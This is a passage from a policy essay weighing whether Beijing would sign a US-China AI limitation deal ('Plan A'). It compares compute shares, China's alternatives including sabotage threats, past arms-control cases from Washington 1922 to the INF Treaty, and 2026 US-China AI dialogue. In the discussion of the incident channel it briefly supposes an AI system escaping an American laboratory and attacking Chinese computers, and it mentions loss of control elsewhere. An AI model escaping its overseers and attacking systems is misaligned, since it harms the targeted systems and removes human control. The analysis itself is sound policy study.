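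Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject limits altogether in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They argue that giving up missiles frees money for other uses, but giving up advanced AI also means losing its civilian benefits. They propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and having both governments direct their AI investment to the joint lab. Each country would get its own version of every model, adapted to its politics and values, and roughly half of the computing power for running the models.

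Separate versions would deal with the Party's worry about political control better than anything in Plan A. But China would lose its independent champion, and its best researchers would work beside Americans. The joint laboratory would protect the two countries from each other only while it remained the best in the world. When Goldstein and Salib criticise a simple promise to share models, they point out that a government could secretly build something better. They propose giving the joint laboratory so much talent and money that nobody could beat it. Without inspections like those in Plan A, Beijing would have to trust that the Americans hadn't kept their best people out of it.

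### Parity or a frozen gap

These designs would leave China in very different positions. The table shows China's share of the two countries' combined compute under each, using Forethought's figures for Plan A.

| Arrangement | China's share | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips after the deal | 9% | Equal only if both share research |
| Plan A in 2040 | 36% | Equal |
| Joint laboratory | About 50% of the compute for running its models | Equal, in separate versions |

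Some commentators on Plan A think Beijing would accept equality with the United States in AI, but never a treaty that fixed it in second place. This fits China's long effort to free itself from American technology. But if takeoff would otherwise turn a modest American lead into an enormous one, stopping now would preserve most of China's position. A Chinese leader who fully believed in a fast takeoff should therefore prefer permanent second place to falling much further behind. The leader might still struggle to defend such a treaty at home, especially to colleagues who expected China to catch up.

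The parity in Plan A also creates a safety problem. Forethought warns that compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 while the deal held AI research back. If the deal then broke down, a takeoff that might have lasted a year would last about two weeks. Forethought leans towards banning new chips and letting software improve slowly, which it considers more stable, and Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. But Beijing would have much less reason to sign such a deal, which would hold China at a tenth of America's compute and waste its ability to build factories and power stations quickly.

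Friedman objects that the terms likely to attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up would make the deal worthwhile for China, but many Americans would see these terms as giving away the lead. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead in place as "technologically enforced containment". A formal treaty would also need the Senate's consent. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in the most important technologies and has no interest in coexistence. Chhabra's evidence is that China is making itself independent of foreign supplies while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. A country that merely feared being cut off might do the same, but senators could vote against a deal without settling which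 explanation is right.

Even Forethought, which is sympathetic to Plan A, thinks it would put China in a much stronger position to win if the race resumed. Anthropic argues that the large lead it favours would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Such a lead might well make Beijing more eager to talk, but it would also give Washington less reason to offer equality.

Mowshowitz agrees that there may be no terms both governments would accept if Beijing demands equality from the outset. But he points out that many agreements looked impossible until the parties signed them, and he thinks AI this powerful would create such large gains that the two sides would probably find a way to share them. In the scenario, the economy does grow by about 85 per cent a year in the early 2030s.

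But gains on that scale can become a threat. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, both countries would become extremely rich, but after ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one and could easily support an overwhelming army. Plan A would therefore have the major powers agree to limit growth as well as AI. So Mowshowitz's argument works only if the deal also prevents either country from turning its share of the gains into dominance. That would require more inspections and limits, which Beijing would like least about the deal.

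Plan A eases Friedman's dilemma a little by raising China's share of compute over several years, so Washington could stop the increase if Beijing cheated. But the United States would hand over its algorithms near the start.

### What Beijing could do instead

China could try to catch up faster. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China for Congress, found that China legally buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment. But the committee blames weak domestic equipment for China's inferior chips and lagging models, and more money won't fix that equipment by 2029. Trying to catch up is the best choice if takeoff is likely to come well into the 2030s, when Chinese factories might supply most of what the country needs.

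Copying and theft are much cheaper. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated every American AI company, though he gives no direct evidence. This option carries little risk of war, since governments rarely fight over espionage. But it would keep China close behind the United States without putting it ahead, and China would still lack enough chips to run what it stole. Theft makes most sense if Beijing expects ideas to matter more than compute and American companies to keep leaking them.

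China could also accept second place in models and try to lead in using them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that Americans overestimate their position by judging the contest mainly on chips, frontier models and cloud computing. Rhodium also considers raw materials, 6G networks and the devices that run AI outside data centres, and finds areas where China could win large parts of the market. This strategy is close to what Chan says Beijing is already doing. It requires little beyond existing plans and threatens nobody's survival. It may be the best strategy available to any country if AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, but a strong position in 6G probably won't help much if superintelligence arrives in 2030.

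The most dangerous option is to threaten to sabotage American AI projects. Goldstein and Salib say that a country falling behind in a race for a decisive technology has a strong incentive to attack before its rival finishes. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, no great power tries to dominate the others through AI because each knows that its rivals would disrupt the attempt, with anything from covert interference to an attack on data centres.

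For Beijing, such a threat has advantages over Plan A. It requires no inspectors, keeps Chinese research secret and covers all of America's compute, including what the country had before any deal. It could also get China better terms in a deal, because Washington will concede more if it expects a race to be damaging. Plan A offers a milder version of the same threat, aimed at new data centres far from either country's cities.

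The threat is hard to use well, however. Beijing can't see the fastest research inside American companies, so it might act against a harmless project or miss the important one. Sabotage would probably only delay a company that had kept copies of its models and methods. Washington could retaliate against Chinese data centres, and its best models are better at hacking than China's. Goldstein and Salib note that it is hotly contested whether either country could disrupt the other's AI without starting a full-scale war. Threatening sabotage makes sense only if Beijing believes that a decisive takeoff is imminent, that it can't catch up and that Washington won't negotiate. But Washington would also have the most to lose by giving in under those conditions.

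A narrower agreement would avoid most of these drawbacks. Friedman suggests crisis hotlines, advance notice of major developments, shared tests for catastrophic abilities and limited access to civilian data centres, in return for some relief from export controls. The Washington think tank IFP wants the US government to use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings on AI and security since 2019. Their results include three reports on what each side means by its terms.

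Agreements like these would reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings, but they wouldn't stop the United States from pulling ahead. They would suit a government that feared a rogue AI or an accidental war more than coming second. Scher and colleagues recommend building up to their full agreement through similar steps, so a narrow agreement wouldn't necessarily rule out a larger one.

The table compares the options, including waiting. The entries are rough judgements.

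| Option | Main cost to China | Chance of avoiding obsolescence | Risk of war | Best if Beijing expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch up faster | Money | Low before 2030, better later | Low | Takeoff well into the 2030s |
| Copy and steal | Tighter American controls | Fair while China can still copy | Low | Ideas to matter more than compute |
| Lead in adoption | Dependence on others' breakthroughs | High in a slow takeoff, low in a fast one | Low | Slow takeoff or none |
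| Threaten sabotage | Retaliation | Uncertain | High | An imminent, decisive takeoff and no deal |
| Wait | Less time to negotiate | Depends on takeoff speed | Low at first | To learn more before it is too late |
| Narrow agreement | Some secrecy | Low by itself | Lower than now | Accidents to be a bigger danger than defeat |
| Sign Plan A | Secrecy and control over its own compute | Good while the deal lasts | Low unless it collapses | A fast takeoff, but not for a few years |

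### When waiting is better than signing

Beijing can do most of these things at once, and to a large extent it already does. It buys and makes chips, learns from American models, spreads AI through its economy and keeps talking. So the real alternative to signing is to keep doing all this and decide later.

A simple calculation shows how confident in a fast takeoff Beijing would have to be to sign now. Suppose that what China gets is its share of the two countries' compute, so Plan A is worth 0.36. Suppose also that if takeoff is slow, waiting will bring China 0.6, because its factories will have time to catch up, and that if takeoff is fast it will bring only 0.1. These last two numbers are invented. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, waiting is better as long as

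0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p > 0.36

which is true whenever p is below 0.48. China's leaders could think a fast takeoff almost as likely as not, accept that it would be a disaster for them, and still reasonably refuse Plan A.

A deal that freezes the gap does much worse. If it leaves China with only 0.09, China does better by waiting, however likely a fast takeoff is. That could change if China fears that a fast takeoff would leave it with nothing because nobody could control the resulting AI. In that case, the freeze becomes better than waiting once the probability of a fast takeoff passes 85 per cent, and Plan A becomes better than waiting at 40 per cent.

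Beijing could also wait too long to prepare for inspections. Astral Codex Ten says that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, while the whole takeoff might last only 18 months, so if Beijing started preparing only when takeoff began, it might finish too late. It could keep the option of a deal open quite cheaply, without committing to sign anything, by finding out where its own chips are and helping to develop the equipment now.

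Signing might even benefit Beijing if it expected the deal to fail. Friedman reports that the deal's proposers see a 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If it collapsed and both sides destroyed the new data centres, China would be back to a tenth of America's compute. But, as Forethought points out, it would keep the American algorithms and would probably have caught up in chip technology too. If neither side destroyed the data centres, China would also have much more compute. Leaders who feared only American dominance could therefore think signing was worth the risk, and Washington would know that. Leaders who also feared losing control of AI would have to consider that, after a collapse, the race would resume so fast that they would have only days or weeks to react.

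## How states that were behind have answered such offers

Other governments have faced the choice that Plan A would put to Beijing. Several times in the past century, a state that trailed its rival in an important weapon had to decide whether to accept limits on it. Some signed and others refused, depending largely on how far behind they thought they were, whether they expected to catch up, what other options they had, and whether the terms were equal.

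### Japan accepts 60 per cent

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the United States scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, Britain 19 and Japan 17. Many of these ships were unfinished. The treaty, signed in February 1922, let the United States and Britain each keep 525,000 tons of such ships and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much.

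Japan had wanted a fleet 70 per cent the size of America's. Naval planners reckoned that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 per cent, Japan would face an American fleet 1.43 times the size of its own and could hope to hold it off. At 60 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large.

The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the lower figure anyway. The historian Sadao Asada sets out Kato's reasoning in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006). Japan couldn't fight the United States without borrowing money, and only the United States could lend enough. The navy already took almost a third of the national budget, and the Americans could outbuild it whenever they chose. Kato thought that without a treaty Japan would fall further behind. Plan A hopes for very similar reasoning in Beijing.

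In return for signing, Japan also got a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer near home. But Japan got only the minimum it would accept on ships. American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent if he held out.

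The deal lasted about as long as its supporters kept control of Japanese policy. Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923. Kato Kanji, an unrelated admiral who had opposed the ratio in Washington, later led the officers who considered it humiliating. In 1930 the government accepted further limits on cruisers, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, who died the next year. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty, then walked out of talks on a new one when the other powers refused it equality.

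Battleships were easier to limit than AI would be. They took years to build and were hard to hide, so the treaty worked without inspectors. A country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, which was enough time for the others to start building. Two years' notice would be useless during an 18-month AI takeoff.

### Two refusals by states that expected to catch up

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the United Nations with a plan to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months.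 The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but Poland and the Soviet Union, whose participation the plan required, abstained.

Stalin refused Baruch's offer even though he thought the American lead was dangerous. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes him telling the head of the Soviet project in August 1945 that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. But Stalin expected to have his own bomb soon. A week after Baruch's speech, a Soviet decree ordered a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by January 1948. It was ready in August 1949, with help from a design that spies had taken from the American project. General Leslie Groves, who had run that project, had thought the Soviets might need twenty years.

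The Soviets would have found the terms hard to accept in any case, because foreign inspectors would have entered their territory while the Americans still had their bombs, and countries friendly to the United States held a majority at the UN. Holloway doubts that a better offer would have stopped Stalin from building a bomb. Either way, fear of being second led Stalin to a crash programme, and the argument for Plan A depends on China not reacting to that fear in the same way.

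China rejected such an offer in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud". Its rules were the same for every country, but the three founders had already carried out hundreds of tests and China none. According to *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, Mao had approved a plan in November 1962 to test a weapon within two years. China carried out the test in October 1964.

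Refusing carried some risk. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson showed in 2000, from declassified papers, that American officials had discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities and tried to find out whether Moscow would help or stand aside. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China got its bomb before anyone acted.

Both refusals came with a more ambitious counter-offer. Gromyko proposed abolishing the bomb within months, and Beijing called for a world conference to abolish all nuclear weapons. A state that is behind loses little by proposing a total ban when it knows the leading state will reject it.

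Unlike countries that are behind in AI, these governments were chasing a fixed target. Once the Soviet Union or China could destroy a few enemy cities, the larger American arsenal mattered much less. By the time a country matches today's best AI model, its rival may have a much better one.

### What China signed later

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in March 1992, after condemning it for years as discriminatory. The treaty does discriminate, because it lets countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and requires all others to promise not to get any. China was one of the five countries allowed to keep their weapons, so joining required little of it and helped to keep other countries from catching up with it.

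China gave up more when it signed the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests. It signed on 24 September, eight weeks after its last test. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and its laboratories had much better computers for simulating explosions. China was agreeing to stay behind permanently in test experience, which makes the ban the best precedent for China accepting an AI agreement that would keep it behind.

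Why it did so is disputed. Its last tests had helped it develop smaller warheads, so it may not have needed more tests. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues in *Social States* (2008) that this doesn't fully explain the decision, and that Chinese leaders also worried about how they would look, especially to developing countries, if they blocked a popular treaty. If he is right, a widely supported AI treaty might appeal to Beijing for reasons largely unrelated to the American lead.

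Even then, China bargained hard over intrusive inspections. It secured a rule that an inspection needs the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council, instead of a simple majority. China has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

A country can stop testing nuclear weapons and still have warheads that deter an attack, however many tests its rival has done. It isn't clear that AI has a similar level of capability that is enough whatever a rival has. If it does, China can reach that level from second place and has little to fear from the American lead. Otherwise, how China acted on nuclear testing in 1996 is a poor guide to what it would do about AI.

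China has been much less willing to limit the size of its arsenal. In 2020 the first Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would happily join "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads, while the United States had about 3,800. China has since passed 600. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China's rise. On that view, China would get better terms if it became stronger before negotiating.

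Beijing also had a military reason to refuse. A small nuclear force survives partly because an enemy doesn't know where all of it is, so declaring it hurts the weaker side more. That reason applies only partly to AI. Data centres are hard to hide and aren't needed for retaliation, though a government that feared sabotage would still hesitate to disclose where its chips are.

### Why Gorbachev signed

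The Soviet Union of the 1980s is the example people most often cite of technological defeat leading to arms control. It had at least as many nuclear weapons as the United States but was far behind in computing. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff until 1984, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country couldn't match American arms for a generation or two. He said that modern weapons depended on computers and that the Soviet defence ministry didn't even have one in every office.

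In October 1986, while preparing to meet President Reagan in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev warned that without an agreement the Soviet Union would be pulled into "an arms race that is beyond our capabilities, and we will lose it", according to notes taken by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. Fourteen months later he signed the INF Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases.

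Scholars disagree about how much the Soviet Union's lag explains its concessions. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline and the growing cost of isolation from Western technology left Moscow with few attractive alternatives. Robert English replied in 2002 that the same decline could have produced a harder Soviet line, and that it took a leader with unusual ideas to make concessions instead.

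The history of Reagan's missile defence programme, often called Star Wars, supports those who doubt that fear of American technology drove Soviet concessions. Pavel Podvig, working from a Soviet official's papers, found in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) that Soviet experts came to believe they could defeat the system with much cheaper countermeasures. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to Star Wars as a condition for a missile treaty, and the INF Treaty became possible. If fear had driven the concessions, Moscow should have conceded most when it was most afraid, but on this point, at least, it signed after it had become less worried.

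The Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 also played a part. Gorbachev afterwards spoke of it as a warning about nuclear war. That summer, Soviet scientists let a private American group set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, an episode Matthew Evangelista covers in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). In September, Moscow agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its territory. These steps were small, but they reduced the secrecy that earlier Soviet leaders had defended for decades.

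China's economy is growing and it leads in many industries, whereas Soviet leaders had had twenty years to notice their country's decline, which was visible in the shops. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons also protected it if a treaty went wrong, and China's would give it some of the same protection.

| Case | How the follower saw the gap | Expected to catch up? | Other options | Terms | Answer |
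|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | Large and likely to grow | No | A building race it couldn't afford | Unequal, with limits on American and British bases | Signed, then left |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Dangerous | Yes, within a few years | Its own bomb | Universal, but the US kept its bombs at first | Refused |
| China, 1963 | Large | Yes, starting with a test within two years | Its own bomb | Equal on paper, harder on a beginner | Refused |
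| China, 1992 | No longer urgent | Already had the bomb | Staying outside | Unequal, in its favour | Joined |
| China, 1996 | Large in test experience | No need | More tests, at a cost to its image | Equal | Signed, not ratified |
| China, 2020 | Large | Partly | A bigger arsenal | Never settled | Refused |
| Soviet Union, 1987 | Large in computing, none in warheads | Not without reform | Cheap countermeasures | Equal result, larger Soviet cuts | Signed |

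Only Japan, in 1922, clearly signed because it expected to lose a race, though the Soviet Union may have done so in 1987. The states that refused all expected to become much stronger by waiting. Most Chinese experts think China is behind in AI, and many expect it to catch up, which makes its position more like the Soviet Union's in 1946 than Japan's in 1922. Seven famous cases aren't enough to estimate a probability, though, and three of the Chinese ones involve the same arsenal at different stages.

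### What China has proposed for AI

The closest case is China's AI diplomacy. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that calls for keeping AI under human control and giving all countries an equal right to develop it. It also opposes exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

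These proposals would suit a country that is behind and intends to catch up. They would weaken the case for American export controls and give China a leading role in setting rules. They set no limit on compute or training runs, which makes them unlike the sweeping bans that Gromyko and Mao's government proposed, but both would require more of the leader than of the follower.

China has also signed statements that others drafted. In November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it endorsed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. But in September 2024 it declined to endorse a document on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

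Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul document had contained a similar principle, so China probably objected to something else in it or to who had written it. The Lima statement was the first limit on the use of AI that the two leaders had agreed on. It required no change in either country's forces, since neither had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and it included no way to verify compliance.

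The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested American restrictions on technology. Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate about China's aims, helped lead the American team. The two sides did not meet again in that format before Biden left office.

### "Because we are in the lead"

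AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that the two countries could discuss it "because we are in the lead". Taken at face value, his remark supports part of the case for Plan A, since China joined the talks while it was behind.

But Bessent was explaining why the Americans felt able to talk. On his account, the American lead makes talks safe for Washington, so Washington has to keep it, whereas Plan A would have Washington share its algorithms. In November he still said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

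The timing of the talks doesn't fit his explanation very well either. Most estimates of the gap in months put the United States several months ahead in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Over that time, the two governments started talking, stopped and started again. The arrival of Mythos in April 2026 and the truce in the trade war were much bigger changes than any change in the gap, and are more likely reasons the talks resumed.

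### Two versions of one agreement

In September, the trade negotiators Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. *China and the US Hold Their First Dialogue on AI* (CCTV News, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results.

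The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their wording on AI is almost the same.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
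| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. It doesn't mean that either government expects superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout. If the two governments can publish different accounts of an agreed name, they could easily disagree about a more complicated obligation.

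More importantly, neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or specifies any consequence for failing to report it. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear how serious an incident would have to be to use the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

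A channel like this could still help if an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese computers, because a quick message might keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. The two countries' militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News, described no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts cited in it considered the working-level contacts important.

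Xi seems to have asked for more AI safeguards than Trump wanted. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a November speech by Bessent. As Kokotajlo's rule predicts, the country in front had less interest in limits. But Xi also risked little by taking this position, because he could expect Trump to refuse.

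### What happened in November

Chinese negotiators had hoped to get down to specifics in the November exchange. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the talks and described the negotiators' aims in *What Will China and the US Discuss in November?* The two sides could agree on how to grade risks (including what counts as a serious loss of control), settle the rules for the incident channel, and bring more countries into the discussion.

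On the second subject, Yuyuan Tantian argues that the channel needs more than a verbal promise. It says the two sides should decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report one. These rules would bring the channel close to a binding agreement. Yuyuan Tantian is a broadcaster's account, so this isn't an official proposal, but the account is unlikely to suggest such rules against the government's wishes.

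On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange would not oblige either country to use the methods. He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

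The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Bessent may have been describing this general principle as applied to war, so the two accounts are compatible. But Beijing had itself published the Lima commitment, and it published no similar commitment this time. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side explained how the understanding would work. Even a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is formally involved in the decision.

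It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised in September. Bessent had presented the summit as part of the dialogue, so the two governments may count their leaders' conversation as that exchange. Xinhua mentions no other session. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's column *US–China AI Dialogue: What Should Come Next?* (2026). The known results are one general principle that both sides endorse and one military understanding that only the Americans have described.

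On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described Chinese chipmakers as "probably many years behind". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the improved relationship, but Xi went ahead with the meeting.

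### What joining talks reveals

Beijing's willingness to talk shows little about whether it would accept binding limits, because it had several other reasons to join the talks. It may have wanted to win relief from export controls, learn about American AI, support the trade truce and present itself as a responsible power. It may also have wanted protection against accidents while still intending to develop AI as fast as it could.

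Joining talks is only weak evidence that China would accept binding limits. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese government willing to accept them has a 95 per cent chance of joining talks, and an unwilling one has an 80 per cent chance. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Beijing was willing should then raise that to only about 12 per cent if it joins.

Agreeing to the reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian describes would be much stronger evidence of willingness. If a willing government had a 60 per cent chance of accepting them and an unwilling one 10 per cent, acceptance would raise the estimated chance that the government is willing from 10 to 40 per cent. The rules would require a government to tell its rival about embarrassing failures, some of which would reveal what its best models can do. The Soviet Union gave evidence of this kind in 1986, when it let in American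 seismometers and foreign military observers before it signed any large treaty.

An agreement by China to report AI accidents would not show that it would let another country inspect its chips or switch them off. It also would not reveal Beijing's motive, because a government that expected to win the race might still agree to report accidents if it feared losing control of AI.

China has also broken off talks for unrelated reasons. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear consultations with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan at the Shenzhen meeting where AI was discussed. Because either side can suspend a dialogue like this, it is easy to join but constrains neither. Abiri suggests that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would require both governments to impose requirements on their own companies, and Trump's reluctance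 in September suggests that Washington might refuse before Beijing does.
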